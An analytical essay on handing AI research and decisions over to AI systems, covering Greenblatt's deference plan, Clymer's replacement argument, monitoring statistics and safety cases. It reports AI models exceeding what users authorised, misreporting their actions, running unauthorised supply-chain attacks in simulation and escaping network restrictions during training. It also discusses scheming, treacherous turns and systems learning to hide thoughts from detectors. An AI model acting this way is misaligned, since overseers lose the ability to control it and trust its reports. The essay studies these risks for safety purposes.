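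Kokotajlo describes how a committee overseeing an obedient superintelligent system could reach this point without noticing. Whenever the committee objected in the past, the system patiently explained why the objection was wrong, and the committee came to agree, having only caused a delay. So when the system negotiates a complicated treaty by itself, nobody objects. The committee could still refuse, but it never will. Its perfect approval record looks the same as that of a committee that checks every plan and has only ever seen good ones. The town could find out which kind of officials it has by slipping a few bad schedules in among the planner's and counting how many they sign.

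An honest and obedient system may still be the wrong one to put in charge. Kokotajlo compares it to a candidate for CEO who would never lie to the board or resist being fired, but who takes far bigger risks than the board would like. He expects the people who run AI projects to trust their systems too early, while the danger is still high, but to hand over decisions too late, when human approval mostly slows things down. He isn't confident about this, and says the CEO comparison might justify the delay in handing over decisions.

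A critic found the idea of a trust handoff vague. A company's employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed over trust. The critic would rather ask how much oversight there is and whether power rests with one AI system or several competing ones. Those seem like better things to measure. The second also shows where the comparison with employees fails, because thousands of copies of one model might all make the same decision at once, which thousands of people rarely do.

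### How much the laboratories have handed over

AI companies are already handing part of the work of building AI to AI systems. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports figures published in September 2026, in which Anthropic rated its research and development on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

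| Measure at Anthropic | August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research and development that Claude leads | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| Research and development in which it leads or collaborates | over 90% |
| AI agents at work at any one time on the main internal platform | about 30,000 |
| Agents' decisions blocked by an automatic monitor | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged for further review each week | about 100,000 |
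| Cases passed to people each week | about 50 |

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would find a problem, work out what to do, test a solution and deploy it by itself. No area that Anthropic measured had reached this level. Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages.

The 26% measures how much of the work Claude does, not how much it decides. A supervisor who often rejects Claude's results and one who never does would both count as AL4. The monitoring figures are better evidence of trust. People see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so they rely on automatic systems to pick out the cases that matter. The low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything forbidden or that the monitor rarely detects it. Anthropic could find out which by planting violations, as the town could with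 its officials.

Gwern argued that competition would push companies to drop human review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi expects the pressure to drop review to prevail even where a developer has designed its product to keep people involved.

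Most of the work that AI systems have demonstrably mastered has a known answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly all of the time fifteen months later. A full handoff would also include choosing which research is worth doing, and that ability is much harder to test.

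### Deferring to the weakest system that can do the work

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set out a plan for such a handoff in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* AI systems would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt thinks this poses huge risks and would much prefer to buy more time, but if developers can't, he thinks it is probably the best strategy available.

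The systems must not secretly work against their overseers while appearing to cooperate (scheming). They must also do well on work that nobody can check, such as deciding which line of safety research is promising. Greenblatt mostly discusses this second requirement and assumes that developers deal with scheming separately.

People would keep the decisions about long-run values, such as how to govern the Earth. The AI systems would stay corrigible to some group of people and hand back the resources and influence they had gained. This division isn't perfectly clean, because a system told not to manipulate anyone has to work out what manipulation means for a successor far more intelligent than itself. Greenblatt accepts that its answer may involve values people haven't settled yet.

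He would defer to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed, which he puts at roughly the level of the best human experts. Such systems are less likely to scheme than stronger ones, easier to oversee and less able to seize power. A stronger system would work faster, but he thinks the extra speed would save little time. Suppose people need three months to prepare the handoff, and the AI systems then have to do work that would take people a year. Preparation and work together take 3.6 months if the systems run at 20 times human speed, and just over 3 months if they run at 500 times.

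Greenblatt's main worry about this part of the plan is that no such modest system may exist. If the work requires learning from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts, a system with that ability could train on far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and might quickly become vastly superhuman. He guesses that the work doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't sure.

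People can also hand over only some of the decisions. If the systems were good at everything except strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later system could make better ones. In the town, the planner would run the pumps while the officials decided whether the region needs another dam.

### Whether each generation improves the next

Greenblatt doesn't expect the first systems to be perfect. He hopes they will start in a "basin of good deference", in which each generation makes its successors better aligned, wiser and more competent at managing the situation. A simple formula shows what this requires. Let $m_k$ stand for how far generation $k$ falls short of what people intended. Then

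$$m_{k+1}=r\,m_k+s$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the inherited faults that survives and $s$ is the new fault that each generation introduces. Suppose the first system has a fault of 10 and $s$ is 2. If each generation removes half of what it inherits, so that $r=0.5$, the faults fall to 7, then 5.5, and settle at 4. If the inherited faults instead grow by a tenth each time, so that $r=1.1$, they rise to 13, then 16.3, and keep rising. Being in the basin means that the first system is good enough to keep $r$ below 1.

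A scheming system would fail this condition however capable it was, because it would protect its faults instead of correcting them. An honest system could also fail if it didn't recognise its faults as faults. Anthropic raises the same danger in its June report, warning in a passage quoted by The Decoder that rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control.

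Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but much less sure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start and a small or moderate lead over outside dangers, such as one month, he puts the chance that the systems manage the risks successfully at ">90%?" (the question mark is his). The overall chance is lower because this estimate assumes a good start, and he doesn't say how likely that is. If a good start had a 60% chance and every bad start ended in failure, a 90% chance of success after a good start would mean a 54% chance overall.

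The systems would also need time to keep improving themselves safely. Greenblatt calls the extra effort needed for safety a tax, and thinks it could be negligible or many times the effort of making the systems more capable. Suppose a rival is three months behind, and building the next generation takes one month. The project stays ahead if making that generation trustworthy takes one more month, but if it takes three more, the rival catches up first, unless the AI systems can gain time, for instance by negotiating an agreement.

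### Passing the work to AI

Josh Clymer, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with AI systems they can trust, and leave the problem of making superintelligence safe to those systems. Systems that worked ten times as fast as people could do five years of work in six months.

Clymer doubts that keeping people involved always adds safety. He imagines a researcher overseeing AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day. If the researcher spent eight hours a day approving the results, each would get less than three seconds. People can also leak secrets, make mistakes or collude with a misaligned system. He therefore compares the AI systems with the people they would replace, instead of asking whether the handoff is safe in absolute terms. The handoff improves safety if the systems are at least as capable as those people and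 will keep behaving as safely as they did in tests.

He offers four ways to justify the second condition, which developers could combine:

- The systems are roughly aligned, and they test themselves on harder tasks as the work gets harder, so that no single step is a large leap.
- Checks and balances among the systems make it hard for them to coordinate a revolt. He compares this to a dictator who stays in power for years although almost everybody wants him gone.
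- AI systems have already done several years' worth of research, under human supervision, on whether to hand over. People sample the records for sabotage and conclude that more human work would hardly change the answer.
- The systems have different goals and can't make deals with each other, so each has a reason to report the others.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones can't train a system to produce good ones. His example was a foundation whose judges always give the prize to the most reassuring essay. A system trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them. Clymer replied that the system could learn how careful people revise their opinions in light of evidence, not just which opinions they hold now. Training might begin with a system that imitates three months of an expert's work. That system would help build one that imitates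 six months, then a year, and so on. Clymer later said he chose this scheme mainly because it was easy to discuss.

Another commenter pointed out that some work can't be divided this way, since ten people with three months each can't always do what one person does in six. A further objection was that a genuinely decent musician might still ruin the economy if put in charge of it, because good behaviour on familiar tasks doesn't guarantee the skills a new task needs. Clymer answered that developers would have to test those skills separately.

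The objection that seems hardest to answer is that if developers catch a system scheming and train it not to think such thoughts, they may only teach it to hide them. One participant suggested discarding the system and training a new one by a different method, using the detector only as a test. This puts much less pressure on the system to fool the detector, but some pressure remains because developers who keep trying methods until one passes are still selecting for systems that pass. Clymer agreed that avoiding this kind of deception is the main problem people have to solve before handing over.

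### What tests at safe stakes can show

The case against any such handoff is that developers can test a system only while they can still stop it. A scheming system that could tell whether they could still stop it would behave well until it could win, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Greenblatt accepts much of this. He says developers have to draw conclusions from the tests about tasks they couldn't have checked, in conditions they "can't afford to run even once".

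Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a system is scheming. If a schemer always behaves well in tests, then 300 clean tests leave the chance at 10%. If it misbehaves in 1% of tests, independently each time, it has only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. By Bayes's rule, a clean record then lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.5%. So the value of the tests depends on how often a schemer would misbehave in them. Weaker systems would probably do so more often, which is another reason to prefer them, but nobody can measure the rate if a schemer always behaves well in tests.

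Greenblatt's tests are aimed at the other requirement, that the system does well on work nobody can check. He suggests several:

- Developers could withhold a field such as string theory from the training data and see how much of it the system works out for itself.
- They could ask it to reproduce research that its authors never published.
- They could deliberately train one version with poor human feedback, then judge it with much better feedback. If it has learned to exploit the reviewers' mistakes, its performance should drop.
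- They could run a trial a fifth as long as the real task.

A system working at 50 times human speed could complete several years of human work in such a trial. But people might then need years to judge the result, because checking a project in philosophy or strategy can take as long as doing it.

Greenblatt expects all this to be a mess if developers have only a few months, and far easier if they have a few years. Opponents of a rushed handoff conclude that the world should slow AI development down, and Greenblatt agrees that this would be better. They disagree mostly about whether it will happen, and what to do if it doesn't.

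Suppose, for illustration, that a handoff today has a 60% chance of going well, and another year of work would raise this to 80%. If there is a 30% chance that a reckless rival causes a disaster during that year, waiting gives only a 56% chance of a good result (0.7 × 0.8), so handing over now is slightly better. If an agreement to slow down cuts the rival's risk to 5%, waiting gives 76%. Anyone who favors an early handoff because of rivals therefore has reason to seek such an agreement first.

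Anthropic's June report says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to The Next Web, the company thinks a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, so it wants a pause that laboratories in several countries could verify. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the main parties disagreed widely in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and President Trump rejected new rules.

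More time helps only if developers use it well. Greenblatt worries that a company might ignore AI systems that advise it to slow down. Its leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk of AI takeover, to a 20% chance with no takeover risk. If an honest system called the company reckless, they might also train it to stop saying so.

### Safety cases and the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

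A staged handoff needs a rule for when to stop. One candidate is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A reviewer can reject a safety case for one weak step, even if no test has failed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to developing AI systems as well as deploying them, and says they can guide decisions about use within the company. This matters for the handoffs Greenblatt and Clymer discuss, because those systems might do all their work inside the laboratory that built them, and a check only before public release would come too late. Greenblatt would ideally want something like a safety case before every increase in capability, but he thinks developers probably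 won't have time.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without asking, and it didn't always report its actions accurately. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had got better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance staying within scope against pushing through obstacles.

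That balance matters for any handoff. A planner that stops at every obstacle saves its overseers little work, but if it never stops, it will eventually bypass an obstacle that someone put there on purpose.

Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour. In simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, the model completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway, for instance because it thought the action was harmless. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it knew it was in a simulation. This makes it harder to say how often it would do the same outside a simulation, but the attacks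 still broke its instructions.

The decision shows that a laboratory will sometimes give up a launch over faults of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the faults that opponents of a handoff fear most, because these faults showed up in testing. A company that shelves a release may also still use the model internally. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline got past its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. A system working at 50 times human speed would do about 125 hours of work in that time.

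### Keeping the ability to take power back

Most discussions treat a handoff as permanent. In August 2026, Cleo Nardo argued that AI systems might hand decisions back, and gave several reasons why they might:

- They conclude that the handoff was a mistake, for example because people overestimated the outside dangers or never agreed to it widely enough.
- They finish a limited task, such as dealing with a rogue AI, and leave the next phase to people.
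- They can go no further without becoming more capable or working in unfamiliar conditions, and can't make themselves trustworthy there.
- They discover that their values are wrong, or that bad values are spreading among them, and are honest enough to say so.

Nardo therefore wants people to keep their decision-making institutions throughout. People would still have plenty to do, because the AI systems might need their help with subjects such as philosophy and would have to keep asking them what they value. Nardo also thinks progress might slow after a handoff, because aligned systems would be alarmed by its speed and might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown.

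The last reason for handing power back is the least dependable, because it relies on a misaligned system being honest about its misalignment. The other reasons are more plausible, but all of them leave the choice to the AI systems. To take power back against the systems' wishes, people would need both institutions and a working override.

A commenter added that institutions can continue to exist formally after the people in them have forgotten how to do the work. Judging someone else's plan doesn't exercise the ability to make one, and people can sound competent in reviews long after they have lost that ability. Suppose the town stops training engineers to run the reservoir, and each year a tenth of those who know how leave. About a third will remain after ten years and about an eighth after twenty, but if the planner does its job well, nothing will go wrong to reveal the loss.

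The town could prevent this by having its engineers run the reservoir without the planner for one month a year. In the earlier example, the planner's access to the inspection report was worth 15 points a year, so the town would lose about 1.25 points if that gain were spread evenly over the year. The engineers would also need to rehearse emergencies, because practice in a quiet month wouldn't fully prepare them for a flood.
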